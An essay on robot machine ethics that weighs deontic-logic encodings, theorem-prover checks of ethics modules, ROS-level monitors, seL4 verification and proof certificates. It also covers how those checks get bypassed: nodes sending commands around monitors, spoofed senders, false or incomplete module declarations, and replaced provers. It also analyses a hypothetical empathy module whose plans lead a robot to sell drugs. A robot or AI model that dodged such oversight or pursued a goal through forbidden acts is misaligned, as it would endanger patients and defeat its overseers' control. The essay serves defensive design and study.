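The third encoding puts the operator in the second half of each conditional, as in needs-money ⇒ Ob(give-money). Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, prefer this form for conditional norms because *p* together with *p* ⇒ Ob(*q*) yields Ob(*q*), whereas *p* together with Ob(*p* ⇒ *q*) does not. Facts can then be written without the operator. But the designer has to write each step of the argument as a norm, including the norm that if the robot ought to have money and has no legal way to get it, it ought to sell drugs. Writing that norm requires the designer to foresee the danger, which leaves little for a theorem prover to find.

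The choice between the last two encodings can determine whether a set of norms is contradictory. Furbach and colleagues show this with a well-known puzzle consisting of four sentences: (1) a person ought not to steal; (2) the person steals; (3) if the person steals, he ought to be punished; (4) if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished. In one version, they write (3) as steals ⇒ Ob(punished) and (4) as Ob(¬steals ⇒ ¬punished). The theft then makes punishment obligatory, while the duty not to steal makes it obligatory not to punish, so the prover derives a contradiction. If Ob is in the same place in both (3) and (4), the contradiction disappears, but one of the four sentences becomes redundant because it follows from another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, many logics of this simple kind have one defect or the other.

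Robots need conditional norms, since a hospital will want its robot to report wrong doses but not correct ones. If two suppliers write their conditionals in different styles, the global check may report a conflict between modules that require the same behavior from the robot.

The Rensselaer group has since moved to a more careful method. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) warn against representing operators such as belief and obligation as ordinary first-order predicates. They write that this approach is the fastest but quickly leads to inconsistencies. These arise because an ordinary first-order prover treats two descriptions of the same person as interchangeable. If the night nurse is the thief, the prover will conclude that a robot that believes the nurse is on the ward also believes the thief is, though the robot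 may not believe this.

The method, called shadowing, replaces every formula that contains an operator such as belief or obligation with a fresh symbol before calling SNARK, so that SNARK cannot substitute anything inside it. If SNARK finds no proof, the program applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds the results to the premises and tries again. In the small logic used to explain shadowing, a duty that the agent believes it has becomes a goal. An agent may fail to reach a goal, so this logic, unlike the encoding without operators, allows for duties to be broken. Shadowing would prevent false alarms from careless substitution, but it would not by itself make the drug-selling proof succeed, because the conditionals would still be facts and not theorems.

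### Rejecting a module or repairing the premises

If a contradiction appears while a module is being installed, the simplest response is to discard that module, which gives priority to those already installed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that an existing module may be safe only until a new one is added, so the problem is not necessarily in the new module. A hospital that installed COLT, the empathy module, before GEN, its source of information, would lose GEN.

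Alternatively, the substrate can repair the premises. It isolates a minimal set that leads to the contradiction, then searches for the consistent set that differs least from the original, measured, for example, by the number of statements added, deleted or changed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take the idea from work on databases with inconsistent entries.

In the corrected drug-selling example, without the operators, the contradiction depends on eight premises: COLT's duty, GEN's two facts, the four conditionals and the ban on crime. Deleting any one of them restores consistency, so there are eight repairs of size one, but their effects differ. If the substrate deletes COLT's duty, the robot no longer has to look after the patient's needs. If it deletes the ban, the robot is allowed to sell drugs. If it deletes the conditional that makes selling drugs illegal, the robot is still banned from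 committing crimes but can no longer infer that selling drugs is one.

The best repair is probably to change the conditional about sources of money to include asking a social worker for a grant. This is also a single change, but it is justified only if the hospital has a social worker, and no theorem prover can determine that from the premises.

Designers could protect the facts and the robot's own rules, and let the substrate alter only the duties and bans that modules contribute. In the drug-selling case, the substrate could then change only COLT's duty. This seems right, though narrowing the duty to meeting the patient's needs by lawful means would be better than deleting it. This protection does not help when two modules conflict with each other. Suppose a pain-relief module makes it obligatory to call a nurse when a patient is in pain, and a privacy module forbids revealing a patient's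 condition. On a shared ward, the neighbours can hear every call. Deleting the duty leaves a patient in pain, and deleting the ban lets the neighbours learn of his illness. Either change is a single deletion that leaves the robot's own rules untouched, so the size of the change gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The number of deletions also depends on how people write their rules. If the pain-relief supplier states its duty twice in slightly different words, removing it takes two deletions, so the smallest repair is to delete the privacy rule instead. A supplier could do this deliberately or just as easily by accident.

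The method does not rank norms by importance. In defeasible logics, a rule holds only until a stronger rule or an exception defeats it, so two norms can conflict without contradicting each other. *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, by Governatori and Mullins, studies logics of this kind for the law, where norms routinely conflict. One of its questions is whether a permission may follow from two conflicting norms, and a substrate would need an answer before it could tell the robot what to do about the nurse. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu moved in a similar direction in their 2021 paper with Giancola on argument adjudication, which considers an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents and decide which of the conflicting reports to accept.

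After a repair, the substrate still has to alter the modules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the new logical information would need to be "propagated" into the software by the inverse of the process that produced the declarations. An engineer could delete a line from a module that stores its rules as a list, but a neural network has no such line. Until somebody changes the network itself, only the declaration is different, and COLT would go on recommending the same plans.

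### False and missing declarations

Everything so far assumes that the declarations are true, but suppliers with no expertise in ethics, like COLT's makers, will often write them.

The easiest way to pass the check is to leave statements out of a declaration. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof, so each statement a supplier adds can create a contradiction but cannot remove one. A module that declares nothing therefore passes whenever the rest of the pool is consistent. If GEN's makers had omitted the statement that the robot has no legal way to earn money, the derivation would have ended at line 5 and COLT would have passed.

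A false statement can do the same if no other module contradicts it. Suppose GEN wrongly records that the robot can earn money legally. Line 5 is then satisfied and the drug sale no longer follows. If another module holds the correct information, the check reports a conflict between the two statements about work, not between the drug sale and the ban. The smallest repair might keep the false statement and discard the true one.

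False declarations can also block honest modules. A supplier trying to keep a competitor off the robot could list as forbidden something the competitor's module has to do. This declaration would pass its own local check, and if it arrived first, the substrate would discard the competitor's module.

To depend less on suppliers, the substrate could reverse the default and refuse any action that a module has not declared, so that suppliers would no longer benefit from leaving actions undeclared. This would be closer to the 2006 demand for a proof. But suppliers would have to list far more than a few duties, and they might respond by declaring almost everything optional. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes another approach, in which a central authority issues the ethics modules and a law obliges AI systems to include and obey them. This authority could write the rules about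 drugs and privacy, but somebody would still have to describe what COLT does.

The third possibility is to construct declarations automatically. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention this without saying how to do it, though they cite general results showing that logic can represent any program. However, a logical record of a program's individual steps describes the program at a much lower level than a statement such as take-care-of-needs. Producing such statements for a neural network would be even harder, if it is possible at all.

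The check can also fail when an honest supplier uses different terms from the robot's knowledge base. If GEN's declaration says "patient-lacks-funds" where the knowledge base says "needs-money", the prover treats the two as unrelated and stops at line 2. The example works because both sides use the same vocabulary and someone has already given the robot the premise that meeting a poor man's needs means giving him money. The global check can combine premises in ways no designer foresaw, but only if designers have supplied the connections between them.

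It also enforces only the rules it has. In the example, the robot's own list forbids only illegal acts, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remark in a footnote that even this ban may not always be proper. The newly invented, still legal drug from their story would also pass the global check. Under the example's premises, selling it would count as another legal activity, so GEN would correctly record that such an activity exists and there would be no contradiction.

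## Where on a robot every action can be intercepted

Module declarations help only at installation. If the ethical substrate is also to approve every action, its designers need a point in the software that every command must pass through. Suppose a hospital robot with wheels and an arm is about to hand two morphine tablets to the patient in bed 12. The command takes at least four forms before it reaches the robot's fingers, and designers could place the check at any of them.

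### From the plan to the motor current

The robot's planner starts with a statement such as "give the patient in bed 12 two morphine tablets at 14:00". A checker at this level can look up the prescription, the last dose and the patient's allergies, because the statement names the drug and the person. But the plan is only data inside one program. An engineer's test script, a remote-control console or a newly installed module can bypass the checker by sending movement commands to the arm without making a plan.

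To carry out the plan, the planner sends ROS messages to other programs, called nodes. One message sets the wheels' destination on the floor plan, another sets the arm's target position, and another opens the gripper. A checker that reads these messages can determine where the robot is going, but to establish that the gripper holds morphine, it has to combine them with others, such as a reading from a barcode scanner. Any program that controls the hardware without using ROS messages bypasses the check.

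Robots routinely contain such programs. Many use ros2_control, a framework that turns a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point, into a stream of joint commands. According to its documentation, in the main loop, drivers read the joint sensors, controllers calculate new commands, and drivers send these to the hardware. A separate thread exchanges ROS messages. As LBR-Stack's *lbr_ros2_control* explains, controllers and hardware drivers communicate through shared memory inside one process, not through ROS topics. A ROS monitor can therefore inspect a trajectory when it arrives, but not the joint commands that follow. ICube Robotics notes that only one controller at a time can claim a joint's command interface, which prevents conflicting commands but doesn't restrict what that controller may send.

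A checker inside this loop would work with joint angles and speeds. If it also had the patient's position, it could calculate that the robot's hand will stop 30 centimetres from his chest, but it could not determine why the hand is going there.

The last form is the torque at each joint, which the arm's electronics produce by regulating the motor current. Some manufacturers let customers send commands at this level. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, a workstation connected by Ethernet can send the company's arm torques, positions or velocities 1,000 times a second. The arm has physical limits, and Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* states that a command that breaks a necessary condition aborts the motion immediately. This check is hard to avoid, since it applies to any program that sends commands. However, it can't distinguish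 between drugs, because two morphine tablets and two paracetamol tablets differ in weight by about a gram, far too little to identify them from the motor current.

The lower the check sits, the harder it is to bypass, but the less information it has. A low-level veto can also be unsafe. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, warns that an emergency stop in mid-stride can make the robot fall uncontrollably. Such robots weigh up to 70 kilograms and often work close to people.

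### Using the low levels to protect a high-level check

A low-level check can't tell what a command means, but it can verify which program sent it. If the arm accepts commands only from its driver, and the driver accepts them only from the ethical substrate, which examines plans, then every command has to pass a check that has access to its meaning. Existing ROS tools supply many of the parts needed for this, although their developers built them for security, not ethics.

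*SROS* (White, Christensen and Quigley, 2016) proposed giving each node a signed certificate that lists what it may publish and receive. To keep nodes from bypassing ROS and opening devices directly, it also used AppArmor, a Linux kernel feature that restricts what each program can access. An AppArmor profile can specify which nodes may use the robot's cameras, its emergency stop or the serial bus, which often connects to motors. Under these restrictions, a rogue planner could neither publish to the arm's topic nor open the arm's device.

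SROS was an addition to the original ROS, and the equivalent tools in the current version, ROS 2, are called SROS2. The design document for access control in ROS 2 calls for "deny by default", so that a node may do only what a rule allows and cannot change the rules that apply to it. This is close to what Anderson asked of a reference monitor. *SROS2* (2022) presents a tool that discovers the necessary permissions from a running system, so developers don't have to write every rule by hand. But a policy produced this way permits whatever the programs were doing at the time, including anything a bad module was doing.

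The protection is also easy to leave off. According to ROS 2's documentation, the security features are off by default, even when all the necessary files are present. After an operator turns them on, a node with a faulty configuration still starts, without security, unless the operator also selects the "Enforce" setting. The survey of four-legged robots reports that many research and operational teams skip the setup because it requires a certificate for every participant and policy files in XML. It also describes a flaw, which Deng and colleagues found in 2022, that let nodes keep their access after an operator had revoked it. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cautions that SROS2 alone does not guarantee security, and that the tools for the original ROS are too poorly developed and maintained to protect it. Developers are still extending SROS2, and ROS 2's *Setting up security* explains how to carry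 SROS2 policies over to Zenoh, an alternative middleware.

Even a perfect SROS2 configuration would control only which nodes may use each topic. A node with permission to send goals to the arm can send any goal, so something also has to check each goal's contents.

### Monitors that read the messages

*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) presents a system for examining message contents in the original ROS, where any node could publish on any topic or shut down another node. Nodes found each other through a central program called the master. ROSRV hides the master behind a firewall and puts its own program in front. When a node looks up a topic, this program returns the address of a monitor, through which the messages then flow. Neither ROS nor the applications need any changes.

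The test vehicle was the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. A ROSRV monitor read the gun's angle from one topic and dropped trigger messages on another while the gun pointed at the vehicle. Huang and colleagues acknowledged two ways to bypass the system. ROSRV recognised senders by their network address, so an attacker on the same machine as a trusted node could impersonate it. Nodes could also contact each other directly unless somebody had configured the network to prevent it. ROSRV was written for an early release of ROS and depends on the ROS master, which ROS 2 no longer has.

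*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026), the most recent work of this kind, handles ROS 2 actions, which are long-running tasks such as driving to a destination. A program sends a goal to an action server, which accepts or rejects it and then reports progress. The paper shows that a monitor cannot simply drop messages that break its rules. If it intercepts a goal before the server receives it, it has to send back a rejection, or the program that sent the goal will keep waiting. Once the server has accepted the goal, dropping progress reports only hides them, and the monitor has to send a cancellation to stop the robot.

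### Harm from individually harmless commands

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried their monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. The robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, a program sent a request to open the gripper. Neither action is dangerous in itself, and the navigation and arm software had no information about what the other was doing. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. The monitor prevented this by tracking whether a drive was in progress and rejecting requests to open the gripper until the drive ended, so the robot drove on with the gripper closed.

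The substrate has to keep a longer record of the robot's actions when the robot hands out drugs. Two tablets at two o'clock and two more at three may each be an acceptable dose but together exceed the daily limit, so the substrate can prevent the second hand-over only if it has a record of the first. If a nurse or another robot gave the first dose, intercepting this robot's commands won't reveal it, and the substrate needs the hospital's records.

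COLT's drug-selling scheme would consist largely of ordinary commands, such as fetching a bottle, heating a liquid and carrying a packet to another ward. A message monitor could stop it only if somebody had written a rule against that sequence. Paltrinieri and Ferrando could write a rule about grippers because they had anticipated the danger. A check on plans could detect the scheme more easily because a plan connects the steps to their purpose, but only if the robot plans the whole scheme together and not one errand at a time.

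### Speech and network traffic

A robot can also do harm by speaking. If the substrate stops the robot from handing over the morphine, the robot can still tell the patient which drawer the tablets are in. The Ethical Substrate Requirement refers to actuators, and a loudspeaker arguably counts as one. But a sentence reaches the speaker's driver as a series of sound samples, so a checker there would have to run speech recognition on the robot's own voice. It is easier to check the text before a speech program turns it into sound. The kernel can then prevent other programs from using the speaker.

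Network traffic fits the requirement less well, because a network card is neither a sensor nor an actuator in the usual sense. Over the network, a robot could order drugs from a pharmacy or send a patient's records to his employer. Programs usually encrypt such messages before passing them to the kernel, so a checker in the kernel can't read them, though it can restrict which programs may contact which addresses. Whoever sets these restrictions has to know which connections exist. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a 2025 disclosure revealed that Unitree robots kept a continuous connection to the manufacturer's servers through a service named CloudSail. The survey describes this as a potential back door that operators might not know about. Such a connection could carry commands to the robot and data from it.

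### The positions of three ethical checkers

Few researchers have put ethical checks on a physical robot. *Machine Ethics*, a survey by Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and others, reported only five known experimental demonstrations at the time. The best-known designs place the check at different points.

Ronald Arkin's group put its ethical governor between the software that selects the robot's behaviour and the low-level controllers. The governor examines only commands to use lethal force. It describes the situation in logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with lists of prohibitions and obligations. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. It then looks for the weapon and release point that would cause the least collateral damage. In one simulation, a drone found enemy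 soldiers gathered in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

The governor can sit low in the control software because releasing a weapon is a single command that remains recognizable at almost every level. No such command exists for handing over a drug, because the same gripper command releases a tablet or a cup of water. The governor also does not check for harm by other means, so it would not stop a drone from flying into a crowd.

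In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) placed their Ethical Layer beside the robot's controller. The controller sends the layer several possible behaviours, which can be long-term goals, tasks or single movements. The layer uses simulation rather than theorem proving to predict how each behaviour would affect the robot and people nearby, and returns a score for each.

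They tested the layer with two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot had the layer, and the other played the part of a human. The arena held two tables, and the researchers designated one of them as dangerous. About once a second, the layer compared up to five destinations for its robot: the two tables and three points along the "human's" predicted path. For each, it calculated the human's safety as

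safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the human's predicted final distance from the dangerous table. If the result was above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.36 metres, the score depended on the robot's own safety and its obedience to orders. Otherwise it depended only on the human's safety. This reproduces the order of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which protecting people comes before obedience and obedience before self-preservation.

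The same program produced the right behaviour in all four experiments:

- The robot was heading for the dangerous table and had no orders. The layer sent it to the safe table.
- The human ordered the robot to the dangerous table. The robot went.
- The human walked towards the dangerous table. The robot stepped into the way, although this brought it closer to the danger than the human, and then returned to its own route.
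- The human did the same after ordering the robot to the safe table. The robot stopped the human first and then carried out the order.

In the experiments, the robot playing the human moved at about 3 centimetres a second. It barely moved between two rounds of scoring, whereas a person at normal walking pace would cover more than a metre in that time. The interceptions also relied on separate collision detection, which stopped both robots whenever they came within half a metre of each other, but a real person might walk round the robot instead of stopping.

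The Ethical Layer does not provide complete mediation, because it only sends scores to the controller, which operates the motors. The layer cannot check behaviours that the controller fails to submit, or commands that another program sends directly to the motors. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) say that a separate layer lets operators activate different versions for different users and circumstances. They count this as an advantage, but a thief could exploit the same flexibility.

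The Rensselaer group's own system for the DIARC robot platform is a stack of four ethical reasoners. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that it falls short of their requirement. The bottom layer does fast, shallow reasoning in a format inspired by UIMA, the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. If this layer classifies a case as needing deliberate reasoning, it passes the case to a second layer, which searches for a similar past decision. If that search is inconclusive, a third layer reasons in the deontic cognitive event calculus. The top layer adds conditional logic, which can express what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

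If DIARC sent every action through the bottom layer, and not only those that seem ethically charged, it would come closer to complete mediation with little added delay. But that layer, the shallowest of the four reasoners, would then determine which actions the other three ever examine. It would have to flag "take the tablets to bed 12" on the one day when the patient has already had his dose.

### Proof times and motor cycles

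The most thorough reasoning is also the slowest. In their paper on mass shootings, Bringsjord and colleagues timed their theorem prover, ShadowProver, on an Apple laptop in two simulations. In one, it had to prove that an attacker's gun must lock, and in the other, that a gun must not lock when police need to shoot the attacker to save lives. The table compares these times with those of the other systems and with the Franka arm's 1 kHz motor loop, which allows one millisecond per command.

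| Check | Time | Motor cycles at 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| ROSRV, one message | a few milliseconds | a few |
| ROSMonitoring, one short action from goal to result | 5 to 8 milliseconds | 5 to 8 |
| Ethical Layer, one round of scoring | about 1 second | about 1,000 |
| ShadowProver, attacker's gun | under 1 second | under 1,000 |
| ShadowProver, police gun | 3 seconds | 3,000 |

Even the message monitors are too slow to approve each motor command separately. The ROSMonitoring figure includes no time for ethical reasoning, because Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured it with a checker that approved everything. In their benchmark of very short computing tasks, monitoring made the median run 6.5 times slower, though they caution against applying this ratio to longer robot actions. Bringsjord and colleagues had not optimised their simulations for speed, but even a prover 1,000 times faster would need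 three milliseconds for the police case, or three motor control cycles.

The gun simulations also show that it matters what a device does while the prover is working. Keeping the gun locked until a proof arrives makes the police officer wait three seconds to fire, while keeping it unlocked gives the attacker up to a second to shoot.

### Approving plans in advance

A natural reply is that the system can check the plan instead of each motor command. A hospital robot decides to deliver the tablets minutes before it reaches the bed, so it can spend three seconds on a proof while it drives. If the substrate approves the plan, the motor loop can run at full speed without calling the prover. A plan with 20 steps would take about a minute to check at three seconds a step, which is acceptable for a delivery round.

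The approval can go out of date, however, while the robot is on its way. A nurse may give the patient his dose, or another patient may lie down in bed 12. The substrate could attach conditions to its approval: the wristband matches the prescription, the records show no new dose, and the patient is awake. A small program could check these conditions at the bedside with simple comparisons, provided the robot's perception is correct, and send the plan back to the prover if any fails. This is stricter than a UNIX-like kernel, which checks only once, when a program opens a device.

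The robot also has to carry out the plan that the substrate approved. If the arm's software selects the wrong bottle, the robot could give a patient morphine when the substrate approved paracetamol. The programs that turn a plan into movement are therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though they make no ethical decisions.

Some actions leave no time for a plan. If the patient stumbles and grabs its arm, the robot has a fraction of a second to hold still, give way or support him. Designers would have to approve such reflexes as general rules before the robot goes into service. The collision detection on the NAO robots was one such reflex, since it stopped them without waiting for the next round of the Ethical Layer. The substrate approves every action only if approving a reflex in advance counts as approving each use of it.

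## What must be trusted, and how much of it can be verified

Even when an ethical substrate rightly approves two morphine tablets for the patient in bed 12, the patient can still be harmed if the motor driver sends a wrong number, the scanner misreads the bottle, or another module moves the arm without going through the check. The trusted computing base includes every part that could cause such a failure. It also includes the robot's data, because a false entry about the patient's last dose can do as much damage as a programming error.

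| Part | What a fault could do | How far verification reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Run the check wrongly, or let a device overwrite the kernel's memory | Even the best kernel proofs assume that the hardware works |
| Kernel | Let a module reach the motors without the check | One small kernel, seL4, apart from some low-level code |
| Drivers and motion controllers | Send the arm a different command from the approved one | Outside the seL4 proofs |
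| Theorem prover | Miss a conflict, or return a faulty proof | Unnecessary where a small program can check each proof |
| Ethical axioms | Permit or require the wrong act | Proofs that a program follows its rules, not that the rules are right |
| World knowledge | Lead from sound rules to a wrong conclusion | No general method, though a hospital can compare single facts with its records |
| Perception | Mistake one patient or bottle for another | No formal definition of "the patient in bed 12" to verify against |
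| Update mechanism | Replace the substrate with software that approves everything | Outside the seL4 proofs, which begin once the kernel has started |

### seL4 as a measure

The successful verification of the seL4 kernel inspired Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves everything that does not need the processor's privileged mode to ordinary programs. This includes device drivers, which Linux normally keeps inside the kernel. The kernel had only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler when Klein, Andronick and colleagues first reported the proof in *seL4*.

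*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account. It describes the kernel at four levels: an abstract specification, which defines the effect of each system call in logical terms; a second specification, which adds the data structures and algorithms; the C code; and the binary that the processor executes. For each neighbouring pair, a proof shows that the lower level does only what the upper level allows. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malicious system call can subvert it.

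Further proofs concern access rights. seL4 represents these as capabilities, which are tokens that programs cannot forge. One proof shows that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Another shows that, if the initial rights meet certain conditions, no program can acquire more rights than the designers' policy grants. Designers of an ethical substrate could use both results by giving the capability for the motor driver to the substrate alone. Every motor command would then have to go through the substrate, which would meet Anderson's requirement of complete mediation.

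By 2014 the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of specifications and proofs. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about 6 person-years. The proof that programs can change only what their rights allow took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could work with the abstract specification and carry the result down to the code.

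The verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. An ethical substrate that has only passed its tests could well contain similar errors.

The proofs also assume that the hardware works, that some hand-written assembler is correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists this omission. The developers review these low-level parts by hand, and the seL4 project notes that other research groups have verified comparable code. It also warns that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

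The seL4 project's assumption about direct memory access matters especially for robots. Direct memory access lets a device such as a camera or network card write to memory without going through the processor. Unless other hardware restricts the device, a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel.

Such assumptions do fail. One of the team's own development boards frequently produced interrupts (signals from devices) that were impossible under the formal model. In the model, the code for handling them would never run, so a programmer who trusted the proof might have deleted it. Such faults can be added to the model only after somebody has noticed them.

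DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried seL4 on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and confined untrusted software, including the camera software, to a separate compartment running Linux. Professional hackers received full control of that compartment but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight.

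Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified, so the trial suggests that a robot maker could protect a substrate from the other modules without proving all of them correct. Camera software doesn't need to control a helicopter's flight, so the kernel can deny it access. But COLT, the empathy module in the 2015 story, needs to be able to send the robot requests to fetch and carry things. Its harmful requests would arrive through the same permitted channel as its helpful ones, and seL4 cannot distinguish between them.

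### A large prover and a small checker

The theorem prover has to tell them apart, and it is much harder to verify than a microkernel. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that adding an ethical substrate would not make verification any easier, and called this "an acute understatement". They saw the shortage of trained people as perhaps the chief obstacle. They hoped crowdsourcing could help, as in a DARPA programme that turned parts of program verification into computer games for people without training. Govindarajulu's doctoral thesis had gone further, with games whose players unwittingly find proofs that a program meets its specification.

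More people would help, but the effort of proof can grow faster than the code. Much of the work on seL4 went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does, for example that every link in a list of waiting programs leads to a real program. Each one needs a proof for the whole kernel, since any operation might break it. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. Every new data structure adds invariants, and every new operation has to preserve the old ones.

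This is likely to be a serious problem for a prover for an expressive logic. It needs rules for obligation, belief, knowledge, intention and time, and elaborate shortcuts to search quickly. The designers will also want to change it as they improve the logic. On seL4, adding a small, independent system call took a day, and updating the proof took less than a quarter of a person-month. A large feature that affected the whole kernel took several person-months to build, and updating the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years.

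Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest in a footnote that treating programs as proof finders would avoid the problem. A large, unverified prover searches for a proof and writes it down, and a small program checks it. Only the checker needs traditional verification.

Checking is easy because a written proof gives the rule and the earlier lines behind each step. In the drug-selling example, line 3 states that the robot gives the patient money, and cites lines 1 and 2. The checker looks up those lines and the conditional that connects them and confirms that they match, without having to work out which conditional to try. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that one robot's rules and facts would come to no more than four million formulas. The prover may have to search all of them, whereas the checker reads only the few that the proof cites.

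The recorded proof is called a proof certificate. It can come from a conventional prover, a person or a neural network, because the check does not depend on its origin.

The seL4 team relied on the same idea. Their proof assistant, Isabelle, keeps the code that must be correct in a small core, and it can export proofs for a separate, simple checker. The proof that the binary matches the C code does not meet this standard because it also depends on two automatic solvers whose results Isabelle had not rechecked by 2014.

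A checker removes only the prover from the trusted computing base. A certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so if a nurse gave the patient his dose by hand and forgot to record it, the robot can still obtain a valid certificate for a second dose. The substrate must also ensure that the premises come from an approved source and that the arm receives exactly the action named in the certificate.

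### Certificates for acting and for refusing

How much a checker helps depends on what the robot needs a proof for. The 2006 method from Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer lets a robot act only with a proof that the action is permissible. That proof can serve as a certificate. Without one the robot does nothing, which engineers call failing closed. The group wanted robots to suspend their behaviour when the automated methods reached no verdict, and to wait for human overseers to decide.

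The global check of 2015 works the other way round, rejecting modules only if the prover derives a contradiction. Anyone can check the proof that comes with a rejection, but an approval is backed only by the prover's report that it found no contradiction.

| What the prover does | A proof is needed to act | A contradiction is needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a valid proof | The robot acts | The substrate refuses |
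| Returns a faulty proof | The checker rejects it and the robot does not act | The checker rejects it and the substrate approves |
| Crashes or runs out of time | The robot does not act | The substrate approves |

The checker in the 2015 design protects against nuisance false alarms but not against missed conflicts, which are the real danger. If someone replaced the prover with a program that always returns "nothing found", the substrate would approve every module.

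Giving a trustworthy prover more time doesn't solve this. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which case applies while it is running. The deontic cognitive event calculus contains first-order logic, so it has the same limit.

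Weaker logics avoid this problem. Standard deontic logic is decidable, meaning that some program always reaches the right answer eventually. The logic that Bringsjord and colleagues chose for their 2006 hospital example, which adds agents and their actions, is also decidable. In such a logic, a completed search that finds no contradiction proves that none exists. But people would still have to trust that the prover completed the search.

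A better certificate for an approval is a model, a description of a situation in which all the premises are true at once. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the same technique for showing that a formula cannot be proved, in which a program finds a situation where the premises are true and the formula is false. A small checker can verify such a description premise by premise. This seems quite feasible for a ward with 20 beds and a list of drugs. It fails when the premises are true only in infinite situations, as happens when rules state that every moment has a later one and that time never loops back.

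The 2006 method also needs such models, because in classical logic contradictory premises prove every statement. Suppose one module records that bed 12 is empty and another records that it is occupied. A prover can then derive that any action is permissible, and the checker will accept the proof because each step is valid.

Contradictions can also arise from ordinary lapses, as in the puzzle about the thief. Bringsjord and colleagues give a medical version, in which a surgeon fails to perform a life-saving operation and, in standard deontic logic, both ought and ought not to tell the patient that it will take place. A robot that recorded the case in this logic could use the contradiction to produce a valid proof that it may switch off a ventilator. A substrate that requires proofs of permissibility should therefore also require a model of their premises, to show that the premises are consistent.

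Failing closed can also be unsafe. For example, a robot that loses its certificate while lifting a patient out of bed can't just stop.

Computer scientists have already used certificates to protect kernels. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the supplier of a program does the hard work of finding a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, and attaches it. The receiving computer checks the proof against the program before running it, so it does not have to trust the supplier. An early use was in small programs that sort network traffic inside the kernel.

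For robot modules, a proof about the code itself would be a clear improvement on supplier declarations, which may be false. A dishonest supplier could not leave out an awkward fact about the program. But the early policies covered matters such as which parts of memory a program may read or write. To prove that COLT will never propose selling drugs, someone would first have to define such a proposal in terms of COLT's code, and nobody is close to doing that for a neural network.

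### Two verified ethical controllers

The verified ethical controllers for robots are much simpler than the proposed substrate. The two best-documented studies used model checking, in which a program tests every state a system can reach against a stated property. Neither controller contains a general theorem prover.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studied a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each available action and discards the worse ones. It puts preventing harm to humans ahead of preventing harm to the robot. In earlier experiments with small wheeled robots, one robot tried to keep two others, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. It saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

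For the verification, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a language their model checker could handle. They also replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot believed both that this human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

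The first program could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because one of the humans sometimes did. A second program calculated that the first human never fell and that the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot could not detect any danger until the humans had moved, and its own first move always took it to a far corner near its goal, where the hole lay between it and the second human.

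Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid, using four abstract actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes. The engine followed its priorities in all 65,536 cases. For example, it chose an action that would drop a human into the hole only if every other action would too. The engine was therefore correct, although in the grid it let the second human fall about 72 per cent of the time.

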